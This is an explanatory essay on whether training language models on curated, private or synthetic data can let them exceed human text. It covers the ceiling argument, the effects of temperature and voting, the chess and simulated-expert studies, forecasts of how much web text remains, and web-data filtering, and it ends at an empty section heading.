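# Can training on synthetic and curated data let language models exceed human text?

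## What it would mean for a model to exceed human text

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model gets its first and broadest training from things people wrote, such as books, web pages, forum posts and code. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models built to mimic humans show capabilities beyond the scope of any one person, even though learning by imitation would seem to limit them to what people can do.

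Developers have tried to get past the apparent limit in several ways. They choose human text more carefully, pay for text that is not on the public web, and have models write new training text, sometimes keeping only the answers that pass a check. How well these methods work depends a good deal on what "past the limit" means.

### Pretraining and the ceiling argument

The first stage of training is pretraining. The training program shows the model a passage, the model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to make the actual next token a little more probable. WBUR's *What happens when you train your AI on AI-generated data?* (2025) describes this loop as guessing the next word, correcting the mistake, and repeating billions of times. The model at the end of this stage, before any further training for dialogue or reasoning, is called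 the base model.

Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a thousand times in the training text, in similar contexts, followed by "Canberra" 700 times, "Sydney" 250 times and "Melbourne" 50 times. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually followed. A model that gives the three cities 70%, 25% and 5% has an average penalty of 1.08 bits. A second model that gives them 98%, 1% and 1% has an average penalty of 2.01 bits, almost twice as much, because the next word was "Sydney" a quarter of the time. Training therefore pushes the second model back towards the frequencies in the human text, including the errors.

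Suppose people continue a passage with probabilities *p*, and the model predicts probabilities *q*. For any passage and any *p*, the model's average penalty is H(*p*) + D(*p*‖*q*). The first term is the unpredictability of the human text itself, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far *q* is from *p*, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So pretraining has one best solution, which is to match the human-text distribution, meaning the probabilities *p* for every passage.

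*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) states the ceiling argument: a generative model learns to imitate the conditional probabilities in its data, so if humans produced the data, one may not expect the model to outperform them on their original objectives. Those objectives differ from the model's. A chess player is trying to win, while a model trained on the player's games learns only to produce the moves such a player would make, including blunders.

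In its strongest form, the argument concerns a perfect imitator, a model with unlimited text, size and computing power that writes exactly as people write. Where experts are right nine times in ten, so is the model. More data and bigger models bring real systems closer to that point but never past it. Because the model's probabilities depend on the passage so far, it continues the opening of a good medical paper as a good medical author would. The ceiling can therefore be higher than the average person's level, but it is always the level of some human author.

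The mathematics is sound. The conclusion needs some further assumptions, though, and they are easier to doubt. One is that the program picks words with exactly the probabilities that the model learned. In practice the user or developer sets a temperature, which decides how strongly the model favours its most probable outputs. At temperature 1 the model in the example answers "Canberra" 70% of the time. At 0.5 the program squares each probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one, and "Canberra" rises to 88%. Close to zero, the model always answers "Canberra" and beats the population it imitated without having learned a single new fact. (Had most people written "Sydney", the same setting would have made it wrong every time.)

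The argument also limits only what a perfect imitator *writes*, not the skill that imitation requires. Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone who posts the product of two ten-digit numbers has probably used a calculator, but a model predicting those digits has to do the multiplication itself. A page of experimental results may have taken a laboratory a year to produce, and the model has to predict them without running the experiments. A model that became good at prediction might therefore have abilities that its ordinary output does not show.

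Pretraining rewards a model only for producing typical text, but a developer can then train it further by rewarding it for being right. The penalty in the example no longer describes what the model learns from this later training, so the ceiling argument stops applying directly. It may still apply indirectly if later training can only select among things the base model could already write.

### Four things that "exceed" can mean

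The weakest claim is that a model outperforms the best single author in its data. Zhang and colleagues report that a model trained on transcripts of chess games sometimes played better than every player in the dataset, which they call transcendence. Abreu and colleagues study the same effect with simulated experts who each know only part of a body of facts. In both studies the researchers choose whose work goes into the data, so a model can outperform every source in its data and still be mediocre by outside standards. Such a result is enough to refute the simple version of the ceiling argument, but not to show that the model is superhuman.

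A model can also do better than the model that wrote its training data, whether that was a different model or an earlier version of itself. In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, rephrase a set of documents many times, then trained it on the rephrasings. Its performance on a reading test about those documents improved by 16.6%, compared with at most 3.5% when they trained it on the originals for up to the same number of tokens. On an anatomy test, with *Gray's Anatomy* as the source, training on rephrasings improved performance by only 3.0%, while looking up relevant passages in the textbook while answering improved it by 12.6%.

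A model can exceed the model that wrote its data and still fall well short of human text. The student improved on its teacher, which was the same model before this training, but the facts came from documents that people had written, and in the anatomy case the training recovered only a fraction of what the book could supply. Using a rewriter with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion added only 1.2% on the reading test, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that repeating the step will compound the gains.

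A stronger claim is that a model has produced a correct result that no person had written. The result must also be of some interest, such as a proof of an open problem or a program faster than any known one. The sum of two random forty-digit numbers would not count, even though it has almost certainly never appeared in print. Unlike the other senses of exceeding human text, this one requires a verifier, a procedure that checks an answer independently of the model that wrote it, because the answer cannot be looked up in the literature. A proof checker is a verifier, and so is a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the output with what it should be. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, points to software problems with tests as typical of a large class of problems whose solutions are hard to find and easy to check.

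The last sense of exceeding human text is doing better than the best people at a task. The standard here is outside the data. It is the performance of the strongest living chess players, the best programmers, or the top specialists in a field. A model might meet this standard without producing anything new, for example by answering questions more reliably than any specialist when all the answers are in textbooks. A new result, in turn, might not show that a model has met the standard, since good mathematicians might have been able to find it in a week but had not looked for it.

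People often confuse these claims, but evidence for one rarely settles another. A chess model can outplay the amateurs it learned from, but that isn't evidence that a model can solve open problems in mathematics. A model could also prove a new theorem without being able to beat mathematicians across their whole subject.

### Curated, synthetic and private data

Curated data is existing human text that developers have filtered, deduplicated or reweighted to raise its quality, without adding new text. They do most of this work for pretraining, which uses a crawl of the web, a large part of which is junk, but they also assemble small, carefully chosen sets of examples for later stages of training.

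Private data, also called proprietary data, is human data that is not on the public web, such as licensed archives, company code, commissioned expert work and records of how users interact with a product. The kinds that come in large amounts suit pretraining. In May 2025 the *New York Times* agreed to let Amazon train on its content. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes several such deals and negotiations, including this one, as a turn to proprietary sources. Commissioned work is expensive and comes in smaller amounts, so it tends to go into post-training, which refines a base model into one that can hold a conversation, write code on request or reason through a problem.

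Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote, wholly or in part. Developers use it in both pretraining and post-training. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real text in pretraining, but considers it effective in post-training, where developers have used it for some time. Transformer's 2024 article *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* describes how Meta used synthetic examples in Llama 3.1 where human examples would be difficult or costly to get, such as for reasoning over very long documents and using search tools. AI companies usually check or filter synthetic data before they train on it. The much-publicised experiments on model collapse, in which quality decays as models train repeatedly on earlier models' output, omitted that step.

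A model can generate far more training text than humans supplied. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens of attempts during its reasoning training, starting from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers.

### How much human text is left

For years the ceiling argument was theoretical, because developers could always improve a model by training it on more of the web. It became a practical concern when they faced the prospect of running out of web text. The most cited forecast comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI paper heavily revised in 2024.

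The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, at about four bytes per token. Multiplying the middle values gives roughly 440 trillion tokens, while a simulation that includes the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of the web text that remains after deduplication seems good enough to train on without much loss, which reduces the stock. But a developer can train on the same text several times before the benefit runs out, and Villalobos and colleagues treat this as increasing the stock up to fivefold. In their summary of the revision, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

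On the demand side, the largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow thirtyfold in a little under four years, by 2028, which is the median year in the forecast. The 80% interval runs from 2026 to 2032. The date depends heavily on how much developers "overtrain", meaning that they train a smaller model on more text than would be most efficient. Many do this because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Overtraining by a factor of five moves the date to 2027, and a factor of a hundred would have moved it to 2025.

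Epoch AI's estimates were similar in a later report. It estimated that the stock of public human text is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, that training sets are growing 2.7-fold a year, and that frontier training runs could use all of this text before 2030. In its 2026 report, Stanford HAI still cited 2026 to 2032 as the period when the text might run out.

The 2022 version of these projections had high-quality text running out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, because it assumed that a good part had to come from books, papers and similar sources. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could do better than such collections, and that repeating text did little harm, so the projected date moved four years later, to 2028. The change of definition may explain some of the stronger claims, such as Elon Musk's statement in January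 2025, reported by the software company SAP, that AI training had exhausted the sum of human knowledge. The largest training sets had grown as big as the supply of good text under the 2022 definition, but were nowhere near it under the revised one. Villalobos told Transformer that he thought the 2030s more likely than 2028.

Outsiders can no longer check how close the leading developers are to using up the stock of human text, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size of the training sets behind several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. The stock is also getting harder to count. Stanford HAI cites one estimate that models have written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

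Progress would continue for a time after developers had used up the text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that enlarging models trained on a fixed body of text could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before the benefit levelled off. Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that people want.

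Developers have mostly talked about synthetic data. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI said things should be all right once models were smart enough to make good synthetic data, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought that generating such data might become a larger part of training; WBUR replayed both remarks. Later statements are about finished products. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model, released in December 2024, on 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in the style of textbooks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in 2025, it said it had used synthetic data in training to provide material a model could really learn from, not just to fill gaps. The Decoder describes both cases in *Reformulating web documents into synthetic data addresses the growing limits* and speculates that OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 wrote GPT-5's synthetic data. The article reports no figure from OpenAI for how much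 was used.

By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's models were already generating around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year, several times the size of the largest training sets of the time. But a model that writes training text by itself can only draw on the distribution it has learned, and the abilities that matter most may lie outside that distribution. Epoch AI gives this as the main reason synthetic data might prove limited. It is the ceiling argument applied to a model's own output. Epoch AI's reply is that developers can put more into synthetic data than the base model would write by itself. A verifier is the clearest case, because a failed test provides information that did not come from the model.

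## How imitating many people can beat each of them

A language model learns from millions of people who know different things and make different mistakes, which makes the ceiling argument harder to believe than it would be for a single author. The model's probabilities blend all these writers. Whether the blend can do better than each of them depends on how the program picks words from those probabilities and on who wrote about what.

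### Averages and votes

Zhang and colleagues define transcendence for a group of *k* people, whom they call experts regardless of skill. Given an input *x*, such as a chess position, expert *i* gives answer *y* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). Each answer earns a reward, and R(*f*) is the average reward for answering a set of test inputs with probabilities *f*. A model *m* trained on the experts' answers transcends them if it earns a higher average reward than the best expert: R(*m*) > max R(*fᵢ*).

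Suppose that all the experts answer the same inputs equally often. A perfect imitator *m* then gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, (*f*₁ + … + *fₖ*)/*k*, as if it picked an expert at random each time and answered as that expert would. The expected reward is a sum of rewards weighted by those probabilities, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards: R(*m*) = (R(*f*₁) + … + R(*fₖ*))/*k*. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so a model that samples its answers at temperature 1 never transcends its experts, however much data it has.

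The proof doesn't apply at lower temperatures, because the model's answers no longer follow the average. Suppose a chess position has one good move and two bad ones, and players choose the good move 40% of the time and each bad move 30% of the time. A model that samples from these probabilities is right 40% of the time, like the players. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right 47% of the time, and at 0.1 it is right 90% of the time. Close to zero it almost always plays the most common move, which here is the good one.

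Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote among the experts, though the winning answer needs only the most votes, not more than half. They prove that a model beats its best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the experts' most common answer would beat that expert.

A model trained on only one player's games can outplay that player. If the player knows the best move but sometimes picks one at random, the random moves are spread across many options, so a model that picks the player's most common move will pick the best one. Imitating two players can produce good moves even when both players prefer bad ones. Suppose both choose the good move 40% of the time, and each chooses a different bad move the other 60%. Averaged across the two players, the good move has a 40% share and each bad move has 30%, so the model picks the good move.

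Voting also amplifies popular mistakes, as it would if most people had written "Sydney". If 60% of the choices are the same wrong move, the vote always picks it.

### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained models with 50 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data represented each game as a line of text listing the moves and the result, with no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

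At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players at any temperature.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions it added more than five. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and because they blunder in different ways, the vote removes many of the blunders. The model was still more likely to lose than to win against Stockfish's easiest setting.

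Zhang and colleagues blame the third model's failure on a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, players rated up to 1500 spread their choices less evenly than the weaker groups did. On this view, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player differs from a 2000-rated one by making errors that other 1500-rated players also make, and voting can't remove shared errors.

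This explanation is plausible, but the chess evidence for it is thin. It comes from three datasets and mostly covers openings and endgames, since almost every position in the middle of a game occurs only once. Diversity and skill also change together, because stronger players agree more often on the good moves. The results would look the same if a small model playing without a board couldn't get much beyond a rating of 1500 whatever its training data. A simulation gives the theory some support. In it, a simple model trained on labels from five people with different errors beat the best of them when they differed enough and the temperature was low.

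Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers in a reading test, though they did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text. They caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Sources that know different things

The proof that sampling can't beat the best expert assumes that all experts write about the same topics in the same proportions, but doctors, for example, write more about medicine than lawyers do. Abreu and colleagues keep the definition of transcendence but drop this assumption, and they distinguish three ways for a model to beat its sources, which they call denoising, selection and generalization. They tested all three in a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts, so that a model could not have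 seen the answers in earlier training. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote the training text.

Denoising is the vote from the chess example, and it requires independent errors. When Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on text from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, it answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer while the other 80 split among many wrong ones, so the right answer usually wins easily. At temperature 1, the model was about as accurate as a single expert. Real people's errors are less independent, because those who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions.

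Selection can work even when they do, as long as people write mostly about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition is that

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) · (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0,

where *r*ₐ(*x*) is expert *a*'s average reward on question *x*, *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that *a* wrote the text about *x*, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. The condition is necessary for transcendence but does not guarantee it.

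If a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, each scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a model trained on that text and sampled at temperature 1 scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, beating both without any voting. If each writes half the text in both fields, the model scores 60%, as the theorem requires. If each writes 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 42%, worse than either.

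In the experiments on selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts stuck to subjects they knew. But even the experts who did this least were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about, and nothing requires people writing on the open web to do the same.

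Through generalization, a model may answer questions that none of its sources can. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film's screenplay, and another knows which award that screenwriter received. Neither can name the award that the film's screenwriter received, but a model that has learned from both might. Abreu and colleagues derive a condition for this by assuming that training favours simple solutions. A model can memorise every two-step answer in its training data separately, or it can memorise the single facts and learn a rule for chaining them. Once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the rule, chaining is the simpler solution, and it also works for chains that the model has never seen.

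In practice this worked only partly. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each of which lay within one expert's knowledge. They then tested it on two-step facts that combined one expert's knowledge with another's. The model got 34% right, against 20% for a baseline that predicted answers from simple patterns in the data, even though the model had learned nearly all of the single facts it needed. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised its score to 37%.

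Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, helped much more. When the model named the screenwriter before naming the award, its accuracy rose above 60%. This step splits a question that no source could answer into two that individual sources could, so selection is enough. The model already had the knowledge but was poor at combining it in a single step.

This goes further than the chess result because the model correctly answered questions that none of its sources could. But the answers only combined facts from those sources, and anyone who had read both experts could have worked them out. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

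### What else imitation could pick up

In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2023) had already arrived at a similar list using a simple mathematical model. In his model, the answer to a question is the sum of contributions from the question's features. People observe some true answers, form beliefs about how much each feature contributes, and write down answers of their own. A computer then learns to predict what they write.

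Suppose a house with a garden and a garage costs $530,000, one with only a garage costs $490,000, and one with only a garden costs $510,000. One valuer has seen the first two prices, so she knows that a garden adds $40,000. Another has seen the first and third, so he knows that a garage adds $20,000. Neither valuer can price a house without a garden or a garage, but a computer trained on both valuers' records can work out that it costs $470,000 ($530,000 − $40,000 − $20,000). Cunningham calls this interpolation, and it is close to what Abreu and colleagues later called generalization.

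In the same model, imitation does not always beat the people being imitated. If there is only one person and they write down everything they have observed, the computer ends up with exactly the same beliefs. If that person leaves some observations out, the computer does worse than they do on new questions. Cunningham conjectures that if people write down guesses about everything, the computer learns the average of their beliefs, and so does worse than each person on the questions that person could answer. He thinks imitation works as well as it does because people tend to write about what they know. He suggests that on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, the most talkative people may be the least accurate.

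Cunningham adds two mechanisms that the experiments with simulated experts did not test. One is that a computer may start with different assumptions (priors) from people's and so find a pattern they have missed. Suppose astronomers had recorded where Venus appeared each night without noticing that its movements repeat. A model that learned the pattern from their records should still give the astronomers' wrong answer if asked where Venus will be in June. It might follow the pattern and answer correctly, but only if given an unusual prompt, such as a record to continue that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be".

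Imitation can also beat individual writers by drawing on their tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive paragraph without being able to write one or explain what makes it persuasive. A model that had learned their judgments could search for the paragraph they would rate highest. This requires training on people's ratings as well as their writing, so it is imitation only in a loose sense.

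These mechanisms matter for Cunningham's strictest definition of "superhuman", which requires a computer to do better on every question than the person who is best at that question. He thinks averaging out noise and combining specialists can easily beat the best single person overall, but that meeting the stricter definition requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. In 2023 he had found no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could. Abreu and colleagues have since supplied some, using two-step facts about an artificial world, which models answered with modest accuracy.

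### Predicting text and writing it

The Venus example depends on text that records the world and not just its author's beliefs. Yudkowsky (2023), a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, uses such text in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* to argue that text can be harder to predict than to write. His version of the multiplication example is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. The list's author only had to multiply, but to predict the primes a model has to factor the product, which is far beyond any person when the numbers are large.

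Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. Someone who can predict exactly which mistake you will make must understand you better than you understand yourself, and need not make it too. An author may also spend hours on a verse that the model has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is harder than being a human, and that a model that became good at it would probably not think as people do.

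Readers objected to the comparison in the comments. They argued that being a human has no top score, since people could always do it better, and that it makes little sense to call one task harder than another without saying how well each has to be done. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point about the brain, which also learns by predicting its next sensory input, a task no one does perfectly either.

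Defenders of the essay retreated to a narrower claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model has reached human ability. That claim seems right, and it refutes the argument that a model can't surpass the people who wrote its data because they wrote it. But training can reward predictions that the model never becomes able to make. Given the list of primes, a model might learn that the missing numbers are odd and roughly how long they are, but nothing more, however long it trains.

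Language models have outperformed people at predicting the next token of web text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages of web text, showing them the correct one after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, the largest model in the comparison, was right 56% of the time, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

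Some of the gap comes from the format, because people are not used to text chopped into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also cite an earlier study of a podcast transcript, in which 50 people together guessed 28% of the words correctly and GPT-2 guessed 36%.

A model also has to give sensible probabilities to all the words that might come next, not just pick the most likely one. To test people on this, Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants a passage with two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. From the answers, they estimated that people would get a higher penalty in pretraining than GPT-2. This result is less secure, since participants could choose from only eleven probabilities and some found the scoring confusing.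 People who predict text well but are bad at stating odds would also score badly on this test.

Predicting whole clauses avoids the problem with tokens. In an experiment in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (2024), 13 people tried to predict 31 clauses from stories, with six or seven people attempting each one. ChatGPT predicted eight clauses at the first attempt that none of them did, though it may have memorised some of the stories.

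Memory probably explains much of the models' lead in general. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews experiments that compare models' predictions with how long people take to read each word, since people read predictable words faster. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, because newer models can predict many words that readers can't.

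Oh and Linzen attribute this to what the models retain. A child may have heard or read 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train models on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than a reader to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". It can also retrieve a character's name from thousands of words earlier in a long Russian novel, when a reader may have forgotten the character.

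Neither advantage requires the kind of inference in Yudkowsky's example of the primes. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) likewise warns that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and may still be poor at planning. Better prediction also doesn't mean better writing. A writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each one is. This is how GPT-2 could predict text better than people but write less coherently.

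## What selected and private human data add

If a model does about as well as the people it imitates, a developer can improve it by having it imitate more capable people. The developer can remove the worse web writing from the training data, or buy or commission writing that isn't on the web.

Most public research on filtering training text uses Common Crawl, a free archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. For years the results were hard to compare because teams usually changed the model and training method along with the dataset. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the model and training method and varied only the data. Its testbed draws on 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Its main score, CORE, combines 22 tests, rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100.

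### From a web crawl to a training set

A web page's HTML surrounds the text that someone wrote with menus, cookie notices and layout code, so a program called an extractor has to pull out the text. Models with 1.4 billion parameters had CORE scores of 24.1 when trained on text from the open-source extractor resiliparse and 24.5 with trafilatura, also open-source, compared with 20.7 for the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.

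The two extractors seem to give about the same scores, but different pages survive filtering depending on which one is used. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran three extractors over the same crawl and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that survived, 61% survived with only one extractor. Pooling the pages gave up to 71% more tokens at about the same scores. The choice of extractor mattered much more for tables. When pages with tables made up a fifth of the training data, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.9 on questions about Wikipedia tables if resiliparse had extracted those pages, and 1.6 if jusText had, because jusText generally deletes tables. *Dripper* (2025) uses a small language model as the extractor, and models trained on its output scored higher than models trained on trafilatura's.

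The next step is deduplication, since the web is full of copies, but removing more of them does not always give a better model. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) went through 96 Common Crawl snapshots from newest to oldest and removed pages that closely resembled others in the collection. This took out as much as 90% of the oldest snapshots and barely improved the resulting model. They then trained one model on what was left of a 2013 snapshot and another on pages removed from it, and the second model was better. The pages that were left had more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because a page that stays online for ten years is more often worth reading than one that disappears. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave a better model.

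Li, Fang and colleagues identify the third step, scoring, as the key to a good training set. They scored pages with a quality classifier, a small model they trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from answers to instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were ordinary web pages. Keeping the top-scoring 10% of the crawl raised CORE from 27.5 to 30.2. CORE rose to 28.6 when a language model judged whether each page was helpful, and fell to 26.1 when they kept the pages that other sites were most likely to link to.

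The choice of examples of good text mattered even more than the method. With models of 7 billion parameters, a classifier that used the instruction answers and forum posts as examples led to a score of 41.0. The same classifier with Wikipedia as its example led to 35.7, slightly below the 36.9 that the best existing dataset had reached without a quality classifier.

FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo and colleagues released in the same month, uses a language model to judge text. Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, emphasizing school-level knowledge, and a much smaller model learned to reproduce the scores. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. When models were trained on equal amounts of text, this filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects where guessing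 earns 25%, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Finally, the developer chooses how much of each kind of text to include. Developers usually added reputable sources, such as Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code. When Li, Fang and colleagues drew a third of the training data from such sources, the CORE score rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4, an older web dataset, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for their own filtered dataset. With a good enough filter, using only web text gave better results on these tests than mixing in the reputable sources. The tests mostly measure language understanding, though, and the team did add code and mathematics for its largest training run. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much computation.

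The improvements since 2024 have been smaller. *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset that balances quality against redundancy and diversity, averages 48.07% on its chosen tests after 200 billion tokens of training, 1.82 points more than the DataComp-LM dataset. The lead is 1.95 points after a trillion tokens. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens and found a clear gain over randomly chosen web text. Its comparison with the FineWeb-Edu method was inconclusive because the two methods used different language models as judges.

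### What selection does to the distribution

Filtering a crawl changes how likely each document is to be drawn, but adds no new documents. Suppose a random draw from the crawl gives document *x* with probability *p*(*x*), and a filter keeps the documents whose score reaches a threshold. If the filter keeps a share *Z* of the crawl, the probability of each kept document becomes *p*(*x*)/*Z*, and the probability of every other document becomes zero. If *Z* is a tenth, each kept document becomes ten times as likely.

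Suppose a model perfectly imitates 100 pages that answer a medical question. Ten are by doctors, who are right 90% of the time, and 90 are by other people, who are right 40% of the time. Sampled at temperature 1, the model is right 45% of the time. If a filter keeps eight of the doctors' pages and nine of the others, a model trained on those 17 pages is right 64% of the time. A filter that kept only the doctors' pages would raise this to 90%, the doctors' own accuracy, and no filter could raise it further. To exceed the doctors, the model still has to take a vote among their answers or combine what they know. A strict filter may make voting less useful by removing the variety that lets errors cancel out.

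Real classifiers also don't select exactly what their designers intended. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier trained to separate a reference set from the web ranks a document by how common such documents are in the reference set, divided by how common they are on the web. Suppose news articles make up 20% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while physics lecture notes make up 2% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. The lecture notes rank higher because their ratio is 200 and that of news is 2, even though news is ten times as common in the reference set.

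When the researchers trained 350-million-parameter models on ever more strictly selected text, accuracy on school science questions generally rose. For most reference sets, however, stricter selection eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference set itself, sometimes worse than a model trained without the filter. Training on the selected web text could even work better than training directly on the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues attribute this to the ratio. A reference set also contains weak documents, and the classifier passes over those that look like ordinary web pages. A model trained on the selected text can therefore do better than one trained on the texts people picked out as good, although people still wrote everything it learned from.

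The classifiers' scores may not measure quality. If higher-scoring text were simply cleaner, a model trained on it should also predict messier text well, because clean text is easier to learn from. Nait Saada and colleagues saw this effect when they mixed clean and messy documents themselves, but not when a classifier sorted the documents. They conclude that classifiers measure something closer to style or subject.

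Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested the effect of style in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by instructing a language model to restructure 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across three classifiers, between 5% and a little over 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Part of the problem comes from the language model that supplied the original scores. Human raters scored 100 pages 0.77 points lower than it did, though the researchers had chosen pages on which the change of style made the most difference.

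### Asking for the best text

Filtering wastes whatever the rejected pages could have taught. A developer can instead put a quality label at the top of each document, train on everything, and put the highest label at the top of the prompt when the model is in use. By Bayes' rule, the text that should follow the label "5" has the distribution

*p*(*x*|5) = *p*(5|*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *p*(5),

which is also the distribution of a dataset from which a filter has removed everything else. For a perfect imitator, then, labels and filters come to the same thing. A real model may gain from labels because it can learn words, facts and grammar from poor documents without having to write like them.

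Labels would be more powerful if the user could ask for one higher than any in the data. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had included the players' ratings in their chess transcripts, none of them above 1500, and had then asked the model for a game by someone rated 2000. No transcript carries that rating, so training does not constrain the answer. The model might treat 2000 like 1500, or it might continue the trend it learned from lower ratings. Better players blunder less, so continuing the trend should help up to a point. But players rated 2000 also find combinations that players rated 1500 miss, and the transcripts contain few if any of those combinations.

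For web text, the label would come from a classifier, and the trend would include everything that the classifier scores highly. A model asked for a 7 on FineWeb-Edu's scale of 0 to 5 might produce text that looks even more like an encyclopedia article but is no more accurate. The filtering experiments suggest that the trend can reverse even within the range of scores in the data. When Nait Saada and colleagues used mathematical web pages as the reference set, the strictest filters lowered accuracy on school science questions, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. Asking for a label higher than any in the data therefore seems most promising where the label measures real performance, as a chess rating does, and even there only for a modest improvement.

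### The costs of strict selection

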